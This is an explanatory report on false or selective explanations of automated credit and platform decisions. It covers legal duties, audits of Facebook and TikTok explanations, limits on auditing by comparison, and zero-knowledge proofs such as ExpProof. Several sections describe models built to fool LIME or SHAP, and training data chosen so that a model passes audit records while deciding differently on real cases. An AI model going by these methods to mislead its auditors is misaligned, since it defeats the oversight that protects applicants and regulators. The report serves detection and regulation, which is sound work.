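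Earnest later introduced a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, with no insight into how it had decided. An employee in that position can only guess, and the resulting letter can mislead the applicant as much as a deliberate lie.

The missing reasons may also have prevented complaints. The attorney general alleged that the use of the cohort default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and an applicant might have complained if the letter had named that rate instead of a substitute reason. In the document, the attorney general does not allege that Earnest left educational inputs off the menu to prevent complaints, but says that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair or deceptive. That could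 be true even if the company was careless rather than dishonest.

The $2.5 million also settled allegations about discrimination, the automatic refusal of people without a green card, and poor testing of the models. The document does not break the sum down by allegation, so it is unclear how much of it was for giving inaccurate reasons.

Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it used interpretable models for its credit decisions and that every reason in every refusal letter could be checked. It must record the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, and list each model's parameters and dates of use. It must keep records of algorithmic decisions for four years. An investigator could use these records to identify the model used in a particular refusal, run the application again and compare the result with the letter. The Massachusetts Attorney General's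 Office can ask for the underlying data, but applicants do not receive them.

### Which misleading explanations would break the rules?

The bank in the loan example could mislead the refused applicant with any of three letters. It could falsely say that the postcode played no part. It could truthfully say that a higher income would have led to approval, but omit the postcode. Or it could report SHAP values calculated against a comparison group that it chose because it made the postcode look unimportant.

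| Letter | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 (if it applies) | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attribution | Forbidden | Almost certainly forbidden | Forbidden |
| True but selective reason | Unclear | Forbidden if it omits a main element | Forbidden if it omits a principal reason |
| Convenient choice of method | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed within limits |

A letter that gives false reasons is the easiest case to condemn, but it can be hard to detect. Rerunning SHAP will not expose a model built to produce misleading SHAP results, so an authority has to compare the model's decisions on real records or inspect the model. If it finds that the reasons are false, it does not have to show that the bank meant to deceive, because the duty is to give accurate reasons. Regulation B excuses clerical and computer errors that a lender made unintentionally despite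 reasonable precautions. That exception would be hard to apply when an employee has to choose from a menu that lacks the right reason, because the employee knowingly picks a wrong one.

Two parts of the European judgment seem to conflict when applied to the selective letter. The Court said that CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. This suggests that a bank can't omit the postcode. But the Court also said that a counterfactual might be enough, and a counterfactual about income need not mention postcodes. The judgment allows a national court to reconcile the two by making the bank list the data it used and say how changes in each would have affected the result, but it doesn't clearly require this.

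Regulation B deals with omissions more directly. If the postcode was a principal reason for the decision, the bank has to disclose it, even if what it said about income is true. But the bank's method for identifying reasons determines which ones count as principal, so the bank can sometimes omit the postcode lawfully by choosing a method that doesn't rank it among them.

Article 86 refers to "main elements" but gives no method for identifying them. Neither European law specifies the reference data or any other setting, so an organisation can choose a method that suits it and still describe that method honestly.

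None of these duties covers recourse well. An organisation can secretly give one group an easier path to approval, as in the experiments by Slack and colleagues, without making a false statement, so this would more naturally fall under discrimination law. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age in any aspect of a credit transaction, which would very likely include advice on how to qualify. But an applicant would need to see other people's letters to discover the difference.

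American law also gives little support to anyone who follows the advice and is still refused credit. The CFPB commentary does not require a lender to keep a counteroffer, which is an offer of credit on different terms, open for any particular time. A suggestion about what might lead to approval is weaker than a counteroffer, so Regulation B is unlikely to make it binding.

The law protects regulators from misleading information more explicitly than it protects applicants. Under the amended AI Act, an operator can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the AI Office, which supervises certain systems for the European Union. "Incomplete" would cover many selective answers. Article 86 contains no such word about the explanations that applicants receive.

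### Explanations on Facebook and TikTok

Outsiders can rarely check a refusal letter, because they don't know what the correct explanation would be. Advertising is easier to study, because anyone can buy an advertisement, choose who should see it, and compare that choice with the explanation the platform gives viewers. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used this approach in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook and the text behind the "Why am I seeing this?" button. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at these volunteers.

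The explanations were often incomplete. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, they named at most one of the characteristics the researchers had selected, however many there were. Facebook seemed to favour the characteristic that the most users shared. If an advertiser targeted people who had a rare and sensitive interest and also used Facebook on a mobile phone, the explanation might mention only the phone. An advertiser who understood this could add a very common characteristic to hide the sensitive one.

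Some explanations were also misleading, because they suggested that the advertiser might have chosen people by age or location when the researchers had set no such condition. This is closer to a false attribution than a selective one, but users could not tell the two apart because the wording looked the same.

The comparison covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's own system also decides which eligible people see an advertisement, and the researchers could not observe that step. They could therefore show that an explanation misdescribed the targeting, but could not fully explain why a particular volunteer saw the advertisement. Since then, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms to disclose the "main" parameters that determine who sees an advertisement, so platforms can again decide what to omit.

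In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) examined the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video, for example that it is popular in their country or resembles videos they have liked. They used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. Some explanations mentioned activity that had never happened, such as comments on similar videos by accounts that had not commented on anything.

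The researchers could not see inside TikTok's recommendation system, so their test was better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. An impossible reason is strong evidence that an explanation is wrong. But if an account has watched many cooking videos and TikTok gives this as the reason for showing another, the fit with the account's history is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because the system may have chosen the video for a different reason.

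Both studies concern platforms, where a misleading explanation usually harms the user less than it would harm a refused borrower. Platforms also produce huge numbers of explanations and may use crude templates. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often banks or employers give wrong reasons. They show that real organisations send people inaccurate explanations, and that outsiders can discover this without the source code when they control the facts being explained. To test a bank this way, an outside auditor would have to submit made-up applications, which is difficult because lenders check identities and credit files.

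### Has anyone proved deliberate manipulation?

Outsiders cannot tell from an inaccurate explanation alone why an organisation produced it. Facebook tended to name the most common characteristic, perhaps to avoid alarming people or perhaps because this was an easy rule for keeping the text short. TikTok's references to comments that nobody had made could have come from a template or from a mistake about what an account had done. In each case, evidence from outside the company is consistent with either possibility.

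Investigators with access to internal records are more likely to establish intent. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office obtained internal messages in its investigation and cites them in describing underwriters' uncertainty and personal biases, but it cites none in which anyone proposed sending a false reason. On the refusal letters, it describes missing menu options and employees who could not see why a model had made its decision.

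The Austrian case also leaves the question open. The Court of Justice recorded "clear indications" that the information CK received was contrary to the facts, but it left the Vienna court to establish what happened. The Court did not accuse the agency of deceiving her on purpose, and the agency might have sent her the result of a different calculation by mistake.

To prove deliberate manipulation, an investigator would need further evidence, such as a message asking for an explanation that left out the postcode, a record of rejected SHAP runs that had ranked the postcode first, or code that treated artificial cases differently from real ones. Such code would be the hardest to explain away, because an honest lender has little reason to detect whether someone is testing its model.

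No case has been proven, but that is only weak evidence that organisations behave honestly. Applicants seldom have the information to recognise a manipulated explanation, regulators seldom publish tests of individual refusal letters, and a company that settles a case can avoid a public finding about its motives. The experiments in earlier sections are not evidence of widespread deceit either, because researchers built the misleading models themselves. So far, the documented failures in credit have come more from poor systems and indifference to accuracy than from sophisticated attacks on SHAP.

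## Can applicants or auditors catch a false explanation by comparing answers?

Applicants and auditors can sometimes prove an explanation false by comparing answers, but can rarely prove one true. If a bank says it refused someone because of a low income and then approves a similar person with the same income, income can't be the whole reason. Finding such a contradiction may take hundreds of comparisons. When each explanation applies to only a tiny share of the population, a thorough check may need more cases than the population contains.

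### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the organisation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he tells one of them that the club doesn't allow white shoes. That person can confirm that they are wearing white shoes, but not that the bouncer stops everyone who wears them.

A bank could do the same in a letter. It could decide by postcode, find a harmless rule that would also have refused the applicant, such as "refuse all low earners", and give that rule as the reason. Suitable rules are easy to find. Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's inputs into those the organisation can admit to using and those it wants to hide. They prove that half of all possible yes-or-no rules based only on the admissible inputs would produce the decision the applicant actually got, because every rule has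 an opposite that reverses all its answers, and exactly one of the two must match. A single letter therefore isn't enough to tell whether the bank used the rule it gave.

An applicant can still catch an explanation that gets their own record wrong. TikTok, for example, explained some recommendations by citing comments that the account had never made. One account in the study by Mousavi and colleagues received that explanation for 34 per cent of its recommended videos. A more careful organisation would avoid being caught this way by mentioning only true facts about the applicant.

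The bouncer's claim that he turned someone away for wearing white shoes fails if someone else in white shoes gets in. In the loan example, the bank refuses a low earner from a marked district and approves a low earner from anywhere else. If these two applicants compared their decisions, they would know that income alone had not decided the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people who match on every admissible input but get different decisions an incoherent pair. They prove that a model produces such pairs if, and only if, it uses an input the organisation wants to hide.

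The two people must match on every admissible input, which is easy if the only input is an income flag but very unlikely if there are 20 detailed inputs. The same model must also have assessed them both. If a bank updated its model between the two applications, its explanations could contradict each other even if it hadn't lied. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings often held only for a short time, so answers collected months apart may not be comparable.

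### How many comparisons does it take?

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often incoherent pairs occur in the German Credit dataset. They trained 30 neural networks and, for each one, took 50 applicants and replaced four of their traits (employment, age, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status) with those of the other applicants. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 per cent.

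If a share $p$ of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding no incoherent pair among $n$ random pairs is $(1-p)^n$. To bring this chance below 1 per cent, a tester needs 107 pairs when all four traits change, and 1,704 when only sex and marital status change. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for 99 per cent confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent.) An applicant can't submit hundreds of invented applications, and an online service can block anyone who tries.

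Testers need to compare fewer pairs of applicants when the model discriminates more. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of otherwise identical people in another, and never favours the second group. One matched pair in ten is then incoherent, and checking 44 pairs gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testers are likely to miss a trait that seldom changes the outcome, but if it does so for 0.27 per cent of 100,000 applicants, it affects 270 people.

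Finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the organisation's explanations are true. In the worst case, a tester would have to try every possible record to rule one out.

### Why refused applicants should not compare only with each other

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that people pool their observations, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing. But a pool of refused applicants may contain no contradictions. In the loan example, everyone the bank refuses is a low earner from a marked district, so even a thousand refusal letters citing low income would be consistent with each other. A contradiction appears only if an approved low earner joins, and such a person has no refusal letter and little reason to take part.

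*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures that capture this difference. Consistency is the share of people with the same explanation who also got the same decision. Sufficiency is the share who got that decision among everyone the explanation could apply to, including people given a different explanation. If a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, sufficiency requires it to give other photographs with zebras the same label, even if it explains one of those labels by a baobab tree.

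In the loan example, everyone who was told "your income was too low" was refused, so the explanation's consistency is 100 per cent. Its sufficiency is only 25 per cent, because the explanation could apply to every low earner, but the bank refuses only the quarter who live in marked districts. To measure sufficiency, an auditor needs the records of approved applicants, which the bank holds.

An auditor also needs the same explanation to appear more than once, since an explanation given only once can't be compared with anything. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 100 per cent. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, one for each end point, the estimated consistency reached 90 per cent only after 4,300 records. They also prove that if every explanation is unique, there are cases in which no finite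 sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one whose consistency is 50 per cent.

SHAP values hardly ever repeat exactly. Coarse rounding raised their estimated consistency on Adult Income from 0.02 to 0.95, but on a chess dataset it stayed at zero. Even when the check works, it is of little use for SHAP, because SHAP values have a fixed total for each score, so two people with identical values must have the same score and decision. This is true even if the bank chose its reference data to hide the postcode or built its model to mislead SHAP.

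### A region and a rule

Even if no two explanations are the same, they can be compared if each one applies to a group of similar people. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the applicant together with a simple rule for that region. For instance, the region might be everyone who earns between £20,000 and £25,000 and has been in their job for less than two years, and the rule might be "refuse". LIME fits this definition if its neighbourhood is treated as the region and its linear model as the rule.

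The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

Here $R_x$ is the region around applicant $x$, $g_x$ is the rule, $f$ is the decision model and $x'$ is a random person from the population. Locality $\lambda$ is the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation uses.

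The auditor in this set-up receives a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each, and cannot choose whom to ask about. It wants to know what share of the explanations have an error above some limit $\gamma$, such as 10 per cent.

To estimate one explanation's error to within about 10 percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 100 people from its region. If the region contains 1 per cent of the population, this takes a sample of about 10,000. If it contains one person in 10,000, it takes a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this dependence on locality is largely unavoidable. For any auditor, some model and set of explanations will lead it to a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if its sample is no larger than

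$$n = \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants and $\epsilon$ is the larger of two tolerances, $\epsilon_1$ for the error limit and $\epsilon_2$ for the reported share. They also describe an auditor that succeeds with a sample of about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. When the tolerances are small, both figures grow roughly as one divided by locality. The successful auditor uses a simple method. It sets aside some of the explanations for testing, uses the rest of the sample to find other people in each region, and counts how often the rule is wrong about them.

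### Why a few people from each region are not enough

An auditor cannot always manage with less evidence by combining a little from many regions, as a simplified version of the lower-bound proof shows. Suppose the error limit is 15 per cent. In a uniform model, every explanation is wrong for 10 per cent of the people in its region, so none exceeds the limit. In a patchy model, half of the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20 per cent, which exceeds the limit. An auditor who sees one person from each region will find errors in about 10 per cent of cases with either model.

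Answers about two people from the same region give an auditor some evidence for telling the two models apart, because the explanation is wrong about both people 1 per cent of the time in the uniform model and 2 per cent in the patchy one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore construct pairs of model families that match more closely. The two families in each pair produce exactly the same pattern of answers until the auditor has many people from a single region, and the auditor needs more of them as the tolerance shrinks.

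This also explains the exponent in the lower bound. With a million equal regions, a random sample of about a thousand people will probably include two from the same region, just as a small class often includes two pupils with the same birthday. Getting ten people from one region takes a far larger sample, and as the number needed from one region rises, the necessary sample size approaches the number of regions.

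### Three spheres

The regions can be extremely small even for a simple model. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the population is split equally among three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which separates approvals from refusals with a flat cut.

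A flat cut can separate two curved surfaces only over a small patch, and the share of a sphere in such a patch shrinks rapidly with each added input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, with five or more inputs, any explanation for a person on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The last column of the table shows the sample size needed to expect 100 people in a region of that size.

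| Inputs | Largest share covered if the error is below one sixth | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 116 billion |

The German Credit dataset has twenty inputs, but real loan data don't lie on spheres, and some explanations of tabular data cover many people. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the Adult Income dataset using anchors, which are sets of conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer. For a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing, one anchor applied to 7,438 test records, and the model gave 95 per cent of them the same answer as him. A stricter anchor applied to 1,690 records and held for 98 per cent of them. An auditor could easily check either anchor. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable when there are few inputs.

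The lower bound is a worst case, so it shows that some combination of model and explanations will defeat the auditor, but a particular bank's may still be possible to audit. Locality also depends on the smallest region among the explanations, so a single explanation with a tiny region makes locality tiny, even if the auditor could check most of the others.

But a bank could exploit this result by giving very narrow explanations, or avoid the check by not stating a region. For example, an American refusal letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason doesn't specify which other applicants the reason applies to. A regulator could require each explanation to state its region and cover a minimum share of applicants, though wider regions would make simple rules less accurate.

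### What a successful check would leave open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing their check is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A rule can match nearly every decision in its region and still give the wrong reason, as the surrogates in the bail study did.

Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, which gives neither a region nor a rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation rules out any way the model might treat other people. If the model can be an arbitrarily large decision tree, SHAP values rule out nothing that the decision itself doesn't already rule out. Pooling SHAP explanations doesn't help, because a large enough tree can reproduce any finite number of them and still decide other cases in any way. Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, counting only what the recipient can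 exclude with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable.

Counterfactuals are easier to check by comparing answers if they come from an exact search, because the model must then reject every record closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual for a complex model reveals only the decision about one other record.

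### How truthful explanations speed up an audit

Explanations can be very useful to an auditor who has good reason to believe them. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) imagine an auditor who chooses records to send to an organisation and receives a truthful decision and explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular input, meaning that changing only that input would alter at least one decision.

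For a linear model, one counterfactual can show which inputs the model uses. The shortest route to the approval line follows the model's weights, so it changes every input that has a nonzero weight and no others. In the loan example, if the two flags could take any value, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual would have an income of 0.46 and a postcode of 0.69, instead of 0 and 1. The postcode has changed, so the bank uses it. The applicant could not act on this advice, because a person either lives in a marked district or does not. The counterfactual that reveals most about a model may therefore differ from the one that helps an applicant most.

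For decision trees, the explanation lists the tests that the record went through. The auditor looks for the suspect input on the list and, if it isn't there, changes one of the tested values to reach another branch. Yadav and colleagues compared this method with trying random pairs of records that differ only in the suspect input, which is essentially the search for incoherent pairs. In the datasets below, the suspect input was sex.

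| Dataset | Levels in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult Income | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Default Credit | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Default Credit | 15 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors were less dependable. In the worst case, a truthful anchor for a linear model covers only records whose decisions the auditor could already work out, so it saves no queries. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on Adult Income to learn the model equally well.

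All these savings depend on the organisation answering honestly. Yadav and colleagues say the auditor has no way to detect an organisation that answers every query from a model other than the one it uses. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check an anchor by sampling records that meet its conditions. But by their formula, measuring its accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 records, while finding an input that changes 1 per cent of decisions takes only 459 random pairs. They therefore advise auditors who expect the organisation to lie to test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

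### What access would change the result?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could do so. They don't specify what kind of access. The most obvious kind is the ability to choose queries, which would let an auditor create records inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. About 265 records would be enough to estimate the explanation's error in that region to within 10 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, whether the region covered a tenth of the population or a billionth.

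However, these records would be artificial, so a model like those of Slack and colleagues could treat them differently. The auditor would also have to create them in realistic proportions. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) prove that sometimes no fixed number of cases is enough to estimate a model's average decision in the region around each person. This holds even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the average also depends on which people are in each region. The problem arises when the model's decisions vary within many separate regions. An auditor with the source code may therefore still need a large set of real applicants' records.

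Access to the model helps only if it is the same model that decided the real applications. *ExpProof* (2025) develops a cryptographic proof that could show an explanation came from a model the organisation had committed to in advance, but notes that the organisation could still have trained that model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

An auditor could also confirm that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals carry information about other people's decisions if the recipient knows the model is a decision tree with a limited number of levels. A bank could disclose that limit without revealing the tree, but applicants would need someone they trust to verify it.

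## Can cryptography prove that an explanation is genuine?

Cryptography can prove that an explanation was generated from a particular model using a particular method, without revealing the model. A bank that has to supply such a proof can't make decisions with one model and explain another, or make the explanation up. But it can still build a model that misleads the explanation method, and the proof will be valid because the bank ran the method correctly on the model it uses.

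### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The bank in the loan example could combine its two weights, 0.6 and −0.4, with a long random number, put them through a standard formula and publish the resulting string of characters. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't find other weights that would give the same string. If the bank left out the random number, a competitor could try likely weights until one pair gave the published string.

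A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank prove a statement about the contents of the envelope without opening it. For the refused applicant, the statement might be that the committed weights give a low earner from a marked district a score below 0. In symbols, the bank proves that it knows a secret $s$ for which

$$C(x, s) = y$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $s$ is the set of weights, $y$ is the decision and $C$ is the calculation, written as a long series of additions and multiplications. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern systems keep the check short. The bank encodes all the steps in a polynomial, and the applicant's software tests it at a few random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a calculation with even one false step will almost certainly fail the test.

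An honest bank can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a proof of a false statement accepted. The applicant learns nothing about the model's weights beyond what the decision and explanation already reveal.

### How ExpProof works

*ExpProof*, a system by Chhavi Yadav, Evan Laufer, Dan Boneh and Kamalika Chaudhuri, applies these tools to LIME. They knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proofs for explanations. The process has four steps.

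1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes commitments to its model weights and to a secret random number. The type of model and the LIME settings can be public.
2. The applicant submits a record, and a second random number, which is public, is added to the bank's secret one. The sum determines which altered copies of the record LIME will use.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
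4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments, without seeing the model.

Neither side can choose the altered copies, because the bank fixes its number first and keeps it secret. The bank therefore can't keep rerunning LIME to push the postcode down the list, since any other set of copies would fail the check.

The proof covers the decision, the model's answers on every altered copy, the linear fit and the selection of the inputs with the largest weights. Proving the linear fit directly would be expensive, because software usually finds the weights by adjusting them over many rounds. In ExpProof, the bank does this search outside the proof and then proves only that no other weights would fit much better. LIME's fit minimises

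$$P(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $X$ contains the $n$ altered copies, $y$ now stands for the model's answers to them, $w$ is the list of LIME weights and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights. A second formula gives a floor below which $P$ cannot go:

$$D(v) = -\frac{n}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2 - v^\top y$$

This works for any list of numbers $v$, provided that no entry of $X^\top v$ is larger than $\alpha$ in absolute value. The bank supplies both $w$ and $v$, and the proof checks that $P(w) - D(v)$ is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$. If $P(w)$ is 0.310 and $D(v)$ is 0.308, no weights could bring $P$ below 0.308, so the bank's weights are within 0.002 of the best possible fit. The proof has to calculate each formula only once, however long the search took. But the tolerance must be very small, because noticeably different weights can sometimes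 fit almost equally well, and the bank could choose among them.

### What the proofs cost

The researchers tested ExpProof on Adult Income, German Credit and Default Credit. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees, with 300 altered copies per applicant. For standard LIME on the networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 kilobytes in size. The table gives averages for the version of LIME they thought most practical.

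| Model | Explanation starts from | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | the applicant's record | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | the decision boundary | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | the applicant's record | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | the decision boundary | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

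The boundary version is for applicants far from the approval line, because LIME has no difference to explain if the model rejects every altered copy. It moves away from the applicant's record in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it changed. This takes longer because the proof also has to cover the model's answers along the way.

At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 refusals would keep one of the researchers' servers busy for about 104 days, which a large lender could afford. But the models tested were tiny, and the reported figures are for explanations that used 300 altered copies, which matched the models less well than those that used 5,000. Storing the networks' weights in the form that the proof software needs also lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent.

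### Which manipulations does a proof stop?

| Manipulation | Does ExpProof stop it? |
|---|---|
| Deciding with one model and explaining another | Yes, if the applicant checks the proof |
| Rerunning LIME until the result is convenient | Yes |
| Inventing or altering the LIME weights | Yes |
| Changing LIME's settings for one applicant | Yes, if the settings are public or committed |
| Choosing convenient LIME settings for everybody in advance | No |
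| Searching for an accurate model with a convenient explanation | No |
| Building a model that misleads LIME | No |
| Picking SHAP's reference data | Not covered |
| Offering a surrogate that is fairer than the model | Not covered |
| Leaving the postcode out of recourse advice | Not covered |
| Secretly altering records to give one group easier recourse | Not covered |

The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would pass a cryptographic check. Each is a single fixed model, so a bank could commit to it and use it for every applicant. Applicants would then receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof attached. The proof could make the explanation more harmful if it persuaded them not to complain.

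ExpProof assumes that the bank trained its model and chose its LIME settings honestly. The researchers suggest a proof of training as a remedy for dishonestly trained models.

### Would a proof of training close the gap?

A proof of training shows that a committed model is the result of a stated training method applied to committed data. It would expose a model that a bank had assembled by hand from a biased rule and a harmless one. An extra penalty like the one Dimanov and colleagues used to flatten a model's response to sex or race would also be hard to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs can keep the data secret but not the training method.

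Most early proofs of training covered simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, a tree-based method popular for data in tables, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents one for large language models. A lender's model is therefore no longer an unusual target for such a proof.

But a bank can follow the training procedure correctly while using data chosen to mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that saves money by denying claims and knows in advance which records an auditor will use to test its model. It chooses training data that make the model decide correctly on those records and deny nearly everything else. Every step of the training is correct, so a proof of training would be valid.

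In their experiments, a model could pass an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy and then be right only about 30 per cent of the time on new cases of the same kind. On three datasets, they also built decision trees that showed almost no gap between men and women on the audit records but close to the maximum gap on other people. A standard statistical comparison of the training and audit data did not reveal the deception. Of the nine published proof schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, though for three of those the finding depends on whether the auditor uses public data. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves a narrower claim than the one an auditor wants to check.

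The same weakness probably affects explanations. A model could learn from its training data to treat artificial-looking records differently from real ones, and a proof of training would not rule this out. Luck and colleagues did not test this on LIME.

They recommend changing the order of events. The organisation first commits to its model, and only then does the auditor draw fresh records and ask for a proof about them. If the auditor draws $n$ records, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ is at most

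$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 records, the chance that a model's measured error rate is more than $\delta$ = 2 percentage points below its true rate is less than one in 1,000. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent and passes models with a measured rate of up to 7 per cent, a model with a true rate above 9 per cent therefore has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing. The organisation usually learns the records during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones next time.

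An auditor can use fresh records of real people to measure a model's accuracy and fairness, so these records would also expose the models of Slack and colleagues.

### Proofs of fairness

Researchers have made more progress on proving that models are fair than on proving that explanations are genuine. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that took 343 seconds to prove a fairness claim about a model with 47 million parameters. It is this fast because it calculates a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, rather than running the model on individual people. The result depends less on who picks the test cases, but the limit can be higher than the unfairness a test would measure.

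In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) used real US mortgage applications from 2022. Their model's four inputs were income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the figures for each batch in less than 4 seconds. The resulting gap between white and non-white applicants was within 0.0029 of the true value for the applications they had held back for testing.

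Uddin and colleagues describe two ways a dishonest bank could still cheat their system. First, the examiner has no separate commitment to the model's weights, so it can't check whether the model in the proof matches one that the bank discloses elsewhere. Second, the examiner supplies a number that determines which applications are tested, but the bank could remove inconvenient applications from the pool beforehand. They propose that banks commit to the whole pool when filing their compulsory mortgage reports, but they have not built this part. Their tools would also need further work to handle gradient-boosted trees, the family of models that includes XGBoost.

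### SHAP and recourse advice

There seems to be no published zero-knowledge proof for SHAP attributions or for counterfactuals. Several recent systems have similar names but do something else. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives guaranteed limits on a neural network's exact SHAP values but does not hide the network. *XorSHAP* calculates SHAP values privately for tree-based models, taking about 4.5 seconds per prediction with 60 trees, but does not give the applicant a proof. *ZK-Value* (2026) and *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) are mainly about how much each training record contributed to a model, rather than how much each input contributed to a decision.

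An exact SHAP calculation with 20 inputs involves more than a million possible groups of known inputs, so a proof would probably cover a random sample of them, chosen jointly as in ExpProof. The bank would also have to commit to its reference data, which would stop it from changing the comparison for one applicant. The data could still be a skewed sample unless an auditor drew them.

Proving one part of recourse advice, that the committed model would approve the recommended record, should take much less computation than ExpProof. The bank has to prove only one run of the model, compared with more than 300 for a LIME explanation. If the bank later refused exactly that record under the same commitment, it would contradict its own proof. This would help applicants who follow the advice and are still refused, though the bank could still replace the model and publish a new commitment.

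It is harder to prove that no smaller change would have worked, because the proof has to show that every closer record would be rejected. *Certified but Private* (2026) is about proving formal guarantees for neural networks without revealing the networks, and the absence of a closer approved record would be roughly this kind of guarantee. Even a proof that the bank ran its usual search on the applicant's true record would block the secret alterations that Slack and colleagues used to give one group easier advice. However, the favoured applicants would have to check that proof, and they have little reason to complain.

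### Is the committed model the one in use?

Each commitment binds the bank to one model, but the bank could make several commitments and show different ones to different people. Applicants need to know that they are all checking against the same one. A regulator could keep a public, dated register of commitments, or an auditor could sign the commitment after testing the model, as Luck and colleagues suggest.

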